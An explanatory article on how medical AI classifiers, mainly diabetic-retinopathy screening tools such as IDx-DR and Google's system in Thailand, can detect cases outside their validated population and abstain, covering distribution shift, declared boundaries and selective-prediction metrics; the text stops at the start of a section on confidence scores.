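# How AI models can recognize cases outside their validated population and abstain

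## Why a tested model can fail on people it was not tested on

Many AI systems in medicine are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph of the retina, to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "diabetic retinopathy" (damage that diabetes does to the retina) or "no diabetic retinopathy". Before a clinic relies on a classifier, somebody measures how often it is right on cases with known answers. The people, equipment and settings represented in those cases are its validated population. The measured accuracy is good evidence of how the classifier will perform on that population, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on anyone else. It will usually still return an answer for people outside that population, often with its usual confidence. An ordinary classifier needs an added mechanism to abstain, which means giving no prediction for a case.

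### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A neural network, the commonest kind of image classifier, passes the pixels of a picture through layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw number for each category on its list. A last step, the softmax function, turns the raw numbers into scores that look like probabilities. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) gives the standard formula. With s for a raw number and n for how many categories there are, the score p of category i is:

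$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Softmax converts a model's raw numbers into shares of a total, so the scores always add up to one. A picture with raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 for three categories gets scores of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A second picture with raw numbers −6, −9 and −10 gets the same scores, because lowering every raw number by ten multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The scores therefore reflect how much the model favors one category over the others, but not how much support there was for any of them.

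A standard classifier always picks one of the categories it was trained on, even when none of them fits. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one on nine categories of retinal photograph. Given a disease outside the nine, or a picture that was not a retinal photograph, it still returned one of the nine, and in the examples they print it gave the wrong diagnosis a high probability. This can happen because training places boundaries between categories where there are examples to separate, but the boundaries extend into regions where there were none. An input unlike everything in the training data can land far from any boundary, and the classifier then assigns it to a category with high confidence. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers going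 back to 2018.

Designers can drop the softmax step and give each category its own yes-or-no score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods on plant diseases, includes a version with five independent scores, all of which can be low at once. This removes the forced choice, but designers must still decide how to interpret a case where every score is low. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that screens for 15 conditions and labels such cases "normal", so a patient with a condition outside those 15 could be told they are healthy.

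### Training, validation and external validation

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns its internal numbers from the training set, developers use the validation set to choose settings such as the model's size, and the test set stays untouched until the end. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) used a typical split to predict deaths in hospital from the records of one American medical center. It set aside 20% of each year's data for testing and divided the rest 70 to 30 between training and validation.

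In medical research, "validation" means measuring how well a finished model performs, and "validated population" uses the word in that sense. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Internal validation tests the model on data from the same population as the training data, such as a random fifth held back from training. External validation tests it on people from a different location, period or setting.

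The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk will turn out to have the disease. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would be ranked in the same order, but even women at extreme risk would then be advised against the surgery they needed.

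Internal validation makes a model look better than it is because a random split gives the training and test sets the same quirks, including ones that have nothing to do with disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test split of X-rays from the same sites. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched for age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched for scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from associations between hip fractures and particular types of patients and machines, which may not hold at another hospital.

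Drops of this kind are common. The same article cites an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that loss came not from flaws in the models but from the new patients being more alike, which made them harder to rank. A sepsis-warning model from the records company Epic, used at hundreds of American hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it at a large academic center. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

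Even a good result in one external validation does not show that a model will work for other patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call such a result a snapshot of one place, time and patient group, and prefer that people not call a model "validated" without saying for whom.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Fernández-Narro and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what changes, writing x for the input and y for the true answer.

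Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x). *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines the layers of the retina on cross-sectional scans. Its developers trained it on scans from one manufacturer's device, and its outlines were worse on scans from other devices. The retina has the same layers whichever machine scans it, but the pixels differed between devices.

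Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, p(y). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written largely by the company's own staff, reports the first trial of AEYE-DS, an American product that screens for the disease. The program found 93% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91% of those without it (its specificity). In that trial 12.3% of participants had the disease, which gives about 114 correct alarms and 76 false ones per thousand people, so 60% of alarms were right. If the program were used in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would give about 46 correct alarms and 82 false ones per thousand. Only 36% of alarms would then be right, although the program would handle each photograph exactly as before.

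The effect is seldom this easy to isolate in real deployments. A chest X-ray system was trained on data in which 48.4% of images were abnormal, then deployed at a Vietnamese hospital where 27.9% were. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. But *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* also lists differences in scanners, diseases and the information available to the radiologists, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

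Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and answer, so that the same findings imply a different answer. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, probably in part because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. By the end, the model overstated the risk nearly threefold. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have missed the error.

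Some of these shifts are easier to detect than others for a program that has to decide about one patient at a time. An unfamiliar scanner may leave traces in the image. But a patient from a clinic where disease is rarer looks like any other patient, and so does a heart patient whose odds have improved since the model was built. Detecting either of these changes requires collecting patient outcomes, because a single input can't reveal them.

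### How much accuracy is lost elsewhere

In the broadest comparison, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) gathered 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of medical AI that had regulatory approval or was in active clinical use. They compared the AI's accuracy with that of clinicians judging the same cases. When patients came from the country or city where the model was developed, AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (P < .001). When the model was used in another city or country, AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .45).

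The difference of nearly nine points in accuracy does not show how much a model loses when used in a new place. Within each study, the AI and the clinicians assessed the same patients, so their results can be compared fairly. But the two pairs of figures come from different studies, of different models and diseases, published over more than two decades. Harder diseases or older software in the studies from elsewhere could explain part of the drop.

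Testing a model at a new site is also only a rough way to test it outside its validated population. Chen and colleagues label these studies out-of-distribution, a term that properly means drawn from a different distribution than the training or validation data. Two similar cities may have much the same patients and scanners, and a model validated only on adults may be used on a child at its original hospital.

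A P value of .45 also does not mean that AI and clinicians were equally good. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, but this difference was not statistically significant either (P = .48), which suggests that there were too few studies to detect even a gap of that size. No studies came from low-income countries. Chen and colleagues argue that a tool no worse than a clinician is still useful where specialists are scarce, but they caution that overworked clinicians with poor equipment set a low standard.

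Deployed AI has shown an advantage in settings close to where it was developed, but that advantage has not been shown to hold elsewhere. These figures are all averages, so they don't identify the patients for whom a model should have abstained.

### Five patients for one eye-screening model

A hypothetical model makes that question concrete. Its makers validated it on adults with diabetes, all photographed with one camera, and it reports either "diabetic retinopathy" or "no diabetic retinopathy". Five photographs arrive:

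1. a nine-year-old with diabetes;
2. an adult with diabetes, photographed with a camera the makers never tested;
3. an adult with diabetes whose photograph is blurred;
4. an adult with diabetes who has a rare eye disease that is not among the model's labels;
5. an ordinary adult with diabetes whose photograph shows borderline signs of retinopathy.

Should the model answer?

Nobody has tested the model on children, so it probably should not give a result for the child, however normal the photograph looks and even though the result might well be right. A maker's statement of intended use would normally exclude the child as well. *CHILDSTAR* reports that a different product, tested in Dhaka on 1,274 people aged 3 to 26, caught 75.5% of those with any retinopathy and correctly cleared 91.8% of those without. So software of this type can work on young eyes, but the average participant was nearly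 17, and another product's results are not evidence about this one.

The effect of an untested camera is less certain. AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% with a desktop camera and 92% with a handheld one, while the layer-outlining model that Ong and colleagues describe performed poorly on unfamiliar devices. A clinic cannot tell from a product brochure whether changing cameras will cause a model to fail. Until the model has been tested with a particular camera, it should abstain on that camera's images or at least attach a warning.

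AEYE-DS gives no diagnostic result if it cannot get a usable photograph. The operator gets three attempts, then three more after drops to widen the pupil, and the program declines if all six fail. More than 99% of participants ended up with usable pictures, so few went without a result. Poor images cause a less obvious problem when developers leave them out of the test data. Ong and colleagues warn that this inflates measured performance. It also means that a blurred picture is outside the validated population even when the patient is inside it.

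The adult with the rare disease is the hardest of the five cases. She has the right age and diagnosis, and her picture is sharp and was taken with the right camera. "No diabetic retinopathy" may be true, but it could still send her home with a disease that is costing her sight. An entry form can't screen her out because nobody knows she has the disease. Skin-cancer software has the same problem. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best program's accuracy, averaged over diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to clinical reality, with diagnoses absent from training proving particularly difficult. The model should not reassure this patient, but software may not be able to detect that her case is a problem.

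The borderline adult is a different case because the developers validated the model on people like him, provided they kept the ambiguous pictures in. The model is still more likely to make an error on him than on a clear case. The standard classifier that Wang and colleagues tested had an average F1 score of 92.20% on its internal test set and 64.74% on an external set of early or ambiguous images. A clinic might reasonably let the model answer, or it might set a confidence threshold and send him to an ophthalmologist. The choice depends on how many mistakes the clinic will tolerate and how many extra photographs its ophthalmologists have time to read.

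## Four meanings of "outside the validated population"

A doctor could reasonably call any of these five patients "outside the validated population", but the phrase would mean something different for the nine-year-old than for the borderline adult. It can refer to at least four boundaries: the limits the maker wrote down, the limits of the data behind the accuracy figures, the edge of the region where those data are dense, and the edge of the region where the model makes few enough errors. A patient can be inside some of these boundaries and outside others, so software that checks only one can miss patients who are outside another.

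### The declared, sampled, statistical and performance boundaries

The declared boundary is whatever the maker has put in writing. The central part is the intended use, which states what the product is for, who should use it, on whom, and with what inputs. Medical products also have indications, which name the condition and the patients, and exclusions, which name people the product should not be used on. Regulators require such statements, but the maker has some choice about where to set the boundary. A cautious maker may set it narrower than the evidence would allow. A phrase like "adults with diabetes" may also be wider than the evidence, because it covers people the trial hardly included.

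The sampled boundary is the edge of the validated population. It is blurry because a group may be represented by only a few people. Suppose a trial included three people over 85 and the model was right about all three. Its true error rate for that age group could still be as high as 63%, since a model that is wrong 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all three right. With 300 correct answers out of 300, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1%.

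The statistical boundary encloses the region where the reference data are dense, so a new case inside it has many similar cases nearby. Somebody has to choose which numbers describe a case, how to measure distance between cases, and how far is too far. A nine-year-old is far from every adult in the data if age is one of the numbers, but may land in the middle of the adults if the description consists only of pixels or of features that a neural network has learned from pixels.

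The performance boundary encloses the cases on which the model's error rate stays below a chosen limit. Finding it takes a group of similar patients with known answers, because the model is either right or wrong about a single patient. Its position is therefore mostly guesswork outside the sampled boundary. It also depends on how the result will be used, since an error rate that is acceptable when the next step is an eye examination may be too high when the next step is surgery.

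The five patients fall on different sides of these boundaries:

| Patient | Declared | Sampled | Statistical | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year-old | Outside | Outside | Possibly inside, if only pixels count | Unknown |
| Untested camera | Outside, if the label names cameras | Outside | Depends on how much the pictures differ | Unknown |
| Blurred photograph | Outside, if the label requires sharp pictures | Outside, if developers removed such pictures | Usually outside | Probably outside |
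| Rare eye disease | Inside | Probably outside | Could be either | Unknown, and a correct answer can still mislead |
| Borderline signs | Inside | Inside | Usually inside | Depends on the error the clinic accepts |

The most dangerous disagreement occurs when a patient is inside the declared boundary but outside the performance one, because nobody at the clinic has a reason to stop. The woman with the rare disease may be such a patient, and so may people from a group the developers did not consider. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of eye-screening programs in clinical use, describes an Australian study of a program trained on retinal images from a Chinese population. The program had a higher false-positive rate among Aboriginal Australians than among other Australians, although a label reading "adults with diabetes" would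 cover both groups.

Disagreement in the other direction costs somebody a useful result, as it may when a clinic turns away the nine-year-old.

### How chemistry, driving and machine learning declare a boundary

Chemists have the most mathematical definition. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe its molecule. Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed in OECD (2004) that a model proposed for regulatory use should have "a defined domain of applicability", along with a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible. The applicability domain is the set of chemicals for which the developer considers the predictions reliable. The model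 checklist in OECD (2023) still includes it.

The principle leaves the method open. For linear models, a common choice is leverage, which measures how far a new chemical lies from the training chemicals:

$$h = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} x$$

Here x is the column of numbers describing the new chemical, including a 1 for the model's constant term. X is the training data, with one row for each of the n chemicals and one column for each of the p numbers in x. The matrix XᵀX records how widely the training chemicals spread and which descriptors vary together. Inverting it makes a given distance count for more in directions where the training chemicals hardly vary.

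The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to p, so their average is p/n. The usual warning level is three times that average, 3p/n. With p = 5 and n = 150, the average is 0.033 and the warning level is 0.1.

Suppose those five numbers are the constant and four uncorrelated descriptors, each rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The formula then reduces to:

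$$h = \frac{1 + z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2 + z_4^2}{150}$$

A chemical three standard deviations from average on one descriptor and average on the other three has a leverage of 10/150, or 0.067, and passes. One that is two standard deviations from average on all four has a leverage of 17/150, or 0.113, and gets a warning.

Leverage can also catch unusual combinations of descriptor values. If the first two descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, as molecular weight and molecular volume might, a chemical 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a leverage of 0.02. A chemical 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first and 1.5 below on the second has a leverage of 0.31, three times the warning level, although checking each descriptor's range separately would not flag it.

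The leverage rule can miss unfamiliar chemicals. A chemical in the middle of a gap, with training chemicals all around it but none nearby, has low leverage. The formula also uses no measured outcomes. If the linear model's assumptions hold, high leverage means a less certain prediction. But a chemical that poisons fish by an unusual mechanism can have ordinary descriptors, and the model can be badly wrong about it without any warning. The leverage cutoff is a statistical boundary, so chemists have to test separately whether errors grow outside it.

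Makers of automated driving systems declare the conditions each system is designed to drive in, called its operational design domain. These can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. One system's domain might be mapped city streets below 50 kilometers an hour, in daylight and without snow. Conditions change during a journey, so the system has to keep checking that it is still inside its domain. If snow starts falling, it has to do more than decline to answer. SAE International, the engineering society whose levels of automation the industry uses, expects a level 3 system to ask the human driver to take over as it nears the edge of its domain. A level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over.

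In machine learning, the usual document is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it performs on different groups. The card's section on intended use has a field for out-of-scope uses, inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Another restricts a model to black-and-white images and directs people with color images to a different model.

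A card also has separate entries for the factors relevant to performance and the factors the developers evaluated, such as groups of people, instruments or environments. If a card lists camera type as relevant but not as evaluated, readers can see the gap between the declared and sampled boundaries. But a card is prose, and it can't stop a user from submitting a text of 50 tokens. Software could easily enforce some of its limits, such as text length, since counting tokens takes one line of code. A limit such as "plants of the Pacific Northwest" is harder to enforce because a photograph of a leaf may not contain the information needed to check it.

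### Checking the declared boundary in software

The most direct safeguard is to have the program check each case against the declared limits before running the classifier. Much of the information this requires can be included in the image file as metadata. Hospitals commonly store medical images in a format called DICOM, in which each file has a header with fields for the patient's date of birth, the machine's maker and model, and the type of scan.

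For the hypothetical eye-screening model, the program could work in this order:

1. Work out the patient's age from the date of birth and the date of the photograph, and abstain if the patient is not an adult.
2. Look up the camera model on a list of tested cameras, and abstain if it is missing from the list.
3. Confirm that the file is a color photograph of a retina showing the required part of the eye.
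4. Measure sharpness and exposure, and ask for another photograph if they are too poor.
5. Run the classifier only if the case has passed every check.

This would stop the child, the untested camera and the blurred photograph. Staff would also know why each case was stopped, and a reason such as "this product is for adults" would help them decide what to do next. The rules are crude near their cutoffs, since a person's retina does not change on the day they become old enough to be eligible, but anyone can inspect the rules and predict which cases they will stop.

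The number of patients a clinic excludes under such rules depends on which rule it applies. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models used in Thailand's national screening program, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. All seven would meet the minimum of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that the American screening program IDx-DR requires, but none is the one camera model on IDx-DR's label.

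EyeArt, a competing product, has the same problem as IDx-DR. Its *Indications for Use* form from the US Food and Drug Administration lists three cameras. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025) reports that researchers in Oslo who compared EyeArt with human graders had to leave out 25 of their 153 volunteers because EyeArt could not analyze pictures from the widefield camera that one hospital had used.

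### IDx-DR and the patients it could not grade

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. The system checks for "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, the stage at which guidelines recommend closer follow-up or an evaluation for treatment.

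According to Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the declared boundary limits the product to people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to a single camera model, the Topcon NW400. The exclusions include pregnancy, blurred vision, floaters, and any past laser treatment, injection or surgery of the retina. A photograph can't show pregnancy and shows floaters poorly if at all, so somebody has to ask the patient. Staff are also instructed not to submit pictures from other cameras.

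*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the company-funded trial that led to the authorization. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. One algorithm checked whether the pictures showed the right area of the retina and had adequate focus, color balance and exposure. If they did not, the operator took up to three sets of pictures, then widened the pupils with drops and took up to three more. A second algorithm made the diagnosis. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these to provide the reference standard.

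After statistical adjustment, the program found 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. These rates cover the 819 people who got a result from both the program and the readers. The readers could grade 852 people in all, and the program gave no result for 33 of them, or 3.9%, which the paper attributes to insufficient image quality. (The FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, counts some missing outputs among the 33.)

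Ten of those 33 people had the disease. If a clinic had sent all 33 home, the program would have caught 173 of the 208 people with the disease, or 83%. Referring all 33 to a specialist would have raised that to 183, or 88%, but 23 of those referred would not have had more than mild disease. Digital Diagnostics tells clinics to retest or refer such patients, and warns that a missing result after pupil-widening drops may be a sign of cataract or of retinopathy that threatens sight.

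Results were not missing at random. The trial had no full comparison for 73 people, made up of the 33 and another 40 whom the readers could not grade. Of these 73, 48% had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of the rest. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest, although the paper reports no significant difference by race. An image-quality check partly screens for cataracts, and it affects older people most.

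The trial also shows that a declared boundary can extend well beyond the sampled one. The label has no upper age limit, but the oldest participant was 84. The 819 people with full results included 12 Asian participants and three American Indian or Alaska Native participants, too few to measure accuracy in either group. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this matters less for their program than for most because it has separate detectors for particular kinds of damage, such as hemorrhages, which doctors recognize as signs of retinopathy in patients of any race. That is a sensible reason to expect similar accuracy across races. The analysis also found no significant effect of race, but it was very unlikely to detect a difference in a group of three people.

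The program gave fewer false alarms among people over 65 than among younger people, probably because younger retinas often have a shiny surface membrane that can look like diabetic damage. If so, a nine-year-old could be even more likely to get a false alarm.

Some participants resembled the woman with the rare disease. Eleven had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program reported that six of them did not have more-than-mild retinopathy. It reported the same for 13 of 26 people with drusen (small deposits under the retina) or wasting of the layer beneath the retina, which can be signs of macular degeneration. The program may have been right about retinopathy every time, and its label includes a warning that it checks for nothing else. But a patient who hears that the eye test was clear may not realize that it didn't check for other diseases.

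Later studies found more patients without a result. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), IDx-DR gave no grade for 89 of 495 patients, or 18%. Of those 89, 81 received a grade from at least one ophthalmologist but none received one from all of them, so the program was declining pictures that were hard for people too. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) found that both sensitivity and specificity fell significantly when the researchers counted patients without usable images. It also found that cataracts and small pupils made usable images harder to get, and that widening small pupils can help.

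A maker that wants to move the declared boundary may need new evidence and changes to the product. Digital Diagnostics wanted a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the modified program and a new trial at eight American practices in 2023. This sort of work would show whether the system is reliable for the patient with the untested camera.

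### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google's experience in Thailand shows how a strict quality check can affect a clinic. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reading could take up to ten weeks. Google's program could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

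Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how the system worked in practice by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. As MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

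Patients whose pictures were rejected were told they would have to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes. They spent time retaking pictures and sometimes tried to edit them until the program would accept them. Editing is worrying because a picture that passes the check only after being edited may be unlike anything in the validation data.

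Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable pictures together with the patient's records. A rejected picture no longer led to an automatic referral. The program's threshold could stay where it was, and fewer people had to travel needlessly.

The program performed well when it gave a result. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The program found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who reread the images as a safety measure. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable pictures, so it doesn't show how many people traveled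 only because of a bad photograph.

Part of the problem was specific to crowded Thai clinics, but part of it came from the threshold. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports a test of Google's system on photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites in India. The system called 20.9% (947) ungradable for retinopathy, while expert graders rejected 13.1% (596), so the system must have rejected at least 351 photographs that the experts could read.

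A quality threshold can also be too lax. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different program at an Indian health center, where human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The program's quality check caught four of the 50. At least 21 of the 50 had cataracts, and the program graded all of those.

A screening program may be least able to grade the people it most needs to reach. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, 28 of the 80 participants with known diabetes (35%) had no gradable picture of either eye, compared with about 10% of the other participants. The people with diabetes were older on average, which probably explains some of the difference.

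### What these checks miss

Even a complete set of rules depends on the information it receives, and some of that will be missing. A photograph may lose its header when exported as an ordinary picture file, and hospitals often strip headers to protect privacy. The developers then have to decide whether to treat a missing age as a failed check, which turns away eligible adults, or let staff type it in, which allows typing errors.

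Information can also be wrong or recorded in an unexpected form. Digital Diagnostics makes the user responsible for labeling each patient's images correctly. If a nurse files a child's photograph under the mother's name, the age check passes. The company's label calls the permitted camera both "Topcon NW400" and "Topcon TRC-NW400", so a program that recognized only one spelling would reject some pictures from the permitted camera.

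An image labeled with the correct camera name can still differ from the validated images if the lens is dirty or the room is too bright. In a test described in the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, IDx-DR's results agreed 99.6% of the time across different operators and cameras. This offers some reassurance about ordinary variation, but the test's 240 sets of images came from only 24 people.

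Traits that nobody recorded are the harder problem. A patient may have a rare eye disease that no doctor has diagnosed, may not know that she is pregnant, or may have forgotten that a doctor at another clinic once diagnosed retinopathy. Race is difficult for a different reason. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how, or even whether, developers should label race and gender. They recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves or stating plainly that the labels record how somebody else perceived them. Without labels, developers cannot tell whether a group was in their validation data, so they cannot warn clinics that it was missing.

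## Abstaining when the model is uncertain

The adult with borderline signs of retinopathy passes every check of the declared boundary. The only hint of trouble is in the model's output, where the scores for "diabetic retinopathy" and "no diabetic retinopathy" may be nearly equal. In selective prediction, the program uses the model's output to compute a confidence score for each case, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

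### When abstaining costs less than answering

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c. The cost of abstaining covers whatever happens next, such as a specialist's time or a patient's second trip, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Let p be the probability of the most likely category. A model that answers with that category is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is:

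$$(1 - p) \times 1 + p \times 0 = 1 - p$$

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, abstaining always carries a penalty of c, and the model's best answer is correct with probability p. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than c. This is Chow's rule, named for C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 for machines that read characters and published a general treatment in 1970.

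If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. At a confidence of 0.75, answering has an expected loss of 0.25, so the model abstains. At 0.90 and 0.97, the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.03, so it answers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls on.

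The right threshold depends on the clinic. If an ophthalmologist works next door, c might be 0.05, and the model should decline even the case at 0.90. If a declined patient has to travel to another town, as some did in Thailand, c might be 0.3, and the model should answer the case at 0.75. With only two categories, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so the model should never abstain in a clinic that sets c above 0.5.

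Chow's rule in this form treats all errors alike, but missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The same reasoning works if each outcome has its own penalty, say 1 for a missed case, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for abstaining. If q is the probability of disease, the expected penalty is q for answering "no disease" and 0.1 × (1 − q) for answering "disease". To minimize the expected penalty, the model should answer "no disease" if q is below 5%, answer "disease" if q is above 50%, and abstain in between, so a patient who is 90% likely to be healthy goes to a specialist.

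### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Two numbers describe how a model performs at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

If a model receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 24 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. The two numbers should be reported together, since a model can reach a selective risk of zero by answering only one easy case.

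Suppose the same model would have made 80 errors if it had answered all 1,000 cases. Declining 200 of them avoided 56 errors and lost 144 correct answers, which left 24 errors in the 800 cases it answered, an error rate of 3%. Declining 200 cases at random would have left the error rate at about 8%. A perfect confidence score would have brought it to zero, because the model gets 920 cases right and had to answer only 800. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the difference between a model's performance and that of a perfect ranking the selective classification gap, which is three percentage points here.

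Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate, and plotting these pairs gives the risk–coverage curve. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) measured one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. With the highest softmax score as the measure of confidence, the network had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything, 2.89% at 90% coverage and 0.42% at 70%. Abstaining on the least confident tenth of the pictures removed more than half of the errors.

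Researchers often compare methods by the area under this curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a few confident errors can dominate the AURC. At low coverage the model has answered very few cases, so a single error raises the selective risk sharply. They propose dividing the wrong answers by all cases instead of only the answered ones, which gives 24/1,000, or 2.4%, in the example above. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, averages this rate over all levels of coverage.

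Ten cases with a single error are enough to show the difference. The error's effect on each measure depends on where the confidence score ranks it:

| Confidence rank of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| Second highest | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Second lowest | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Lowest | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error down one place changes the AURC nine times as much at the top of the ranking as at the bottom, but it changes the AUGRC by 0.01 either way.

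AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors than its rival. The rival's most confident "errors" were largely ambiguous or mislabeled pictures. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. A heavy penalty for confident errors is defensible, since no practical threshold will catch them, but AURC imposes one mainly because its denominator shrinks as coverage falls. A clinic that has already chosen its threshold needs the coverage and selective risk at that threshold, measured on patients like its own, rather than AURC or AUGRC.

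### Where the confidence score comes from

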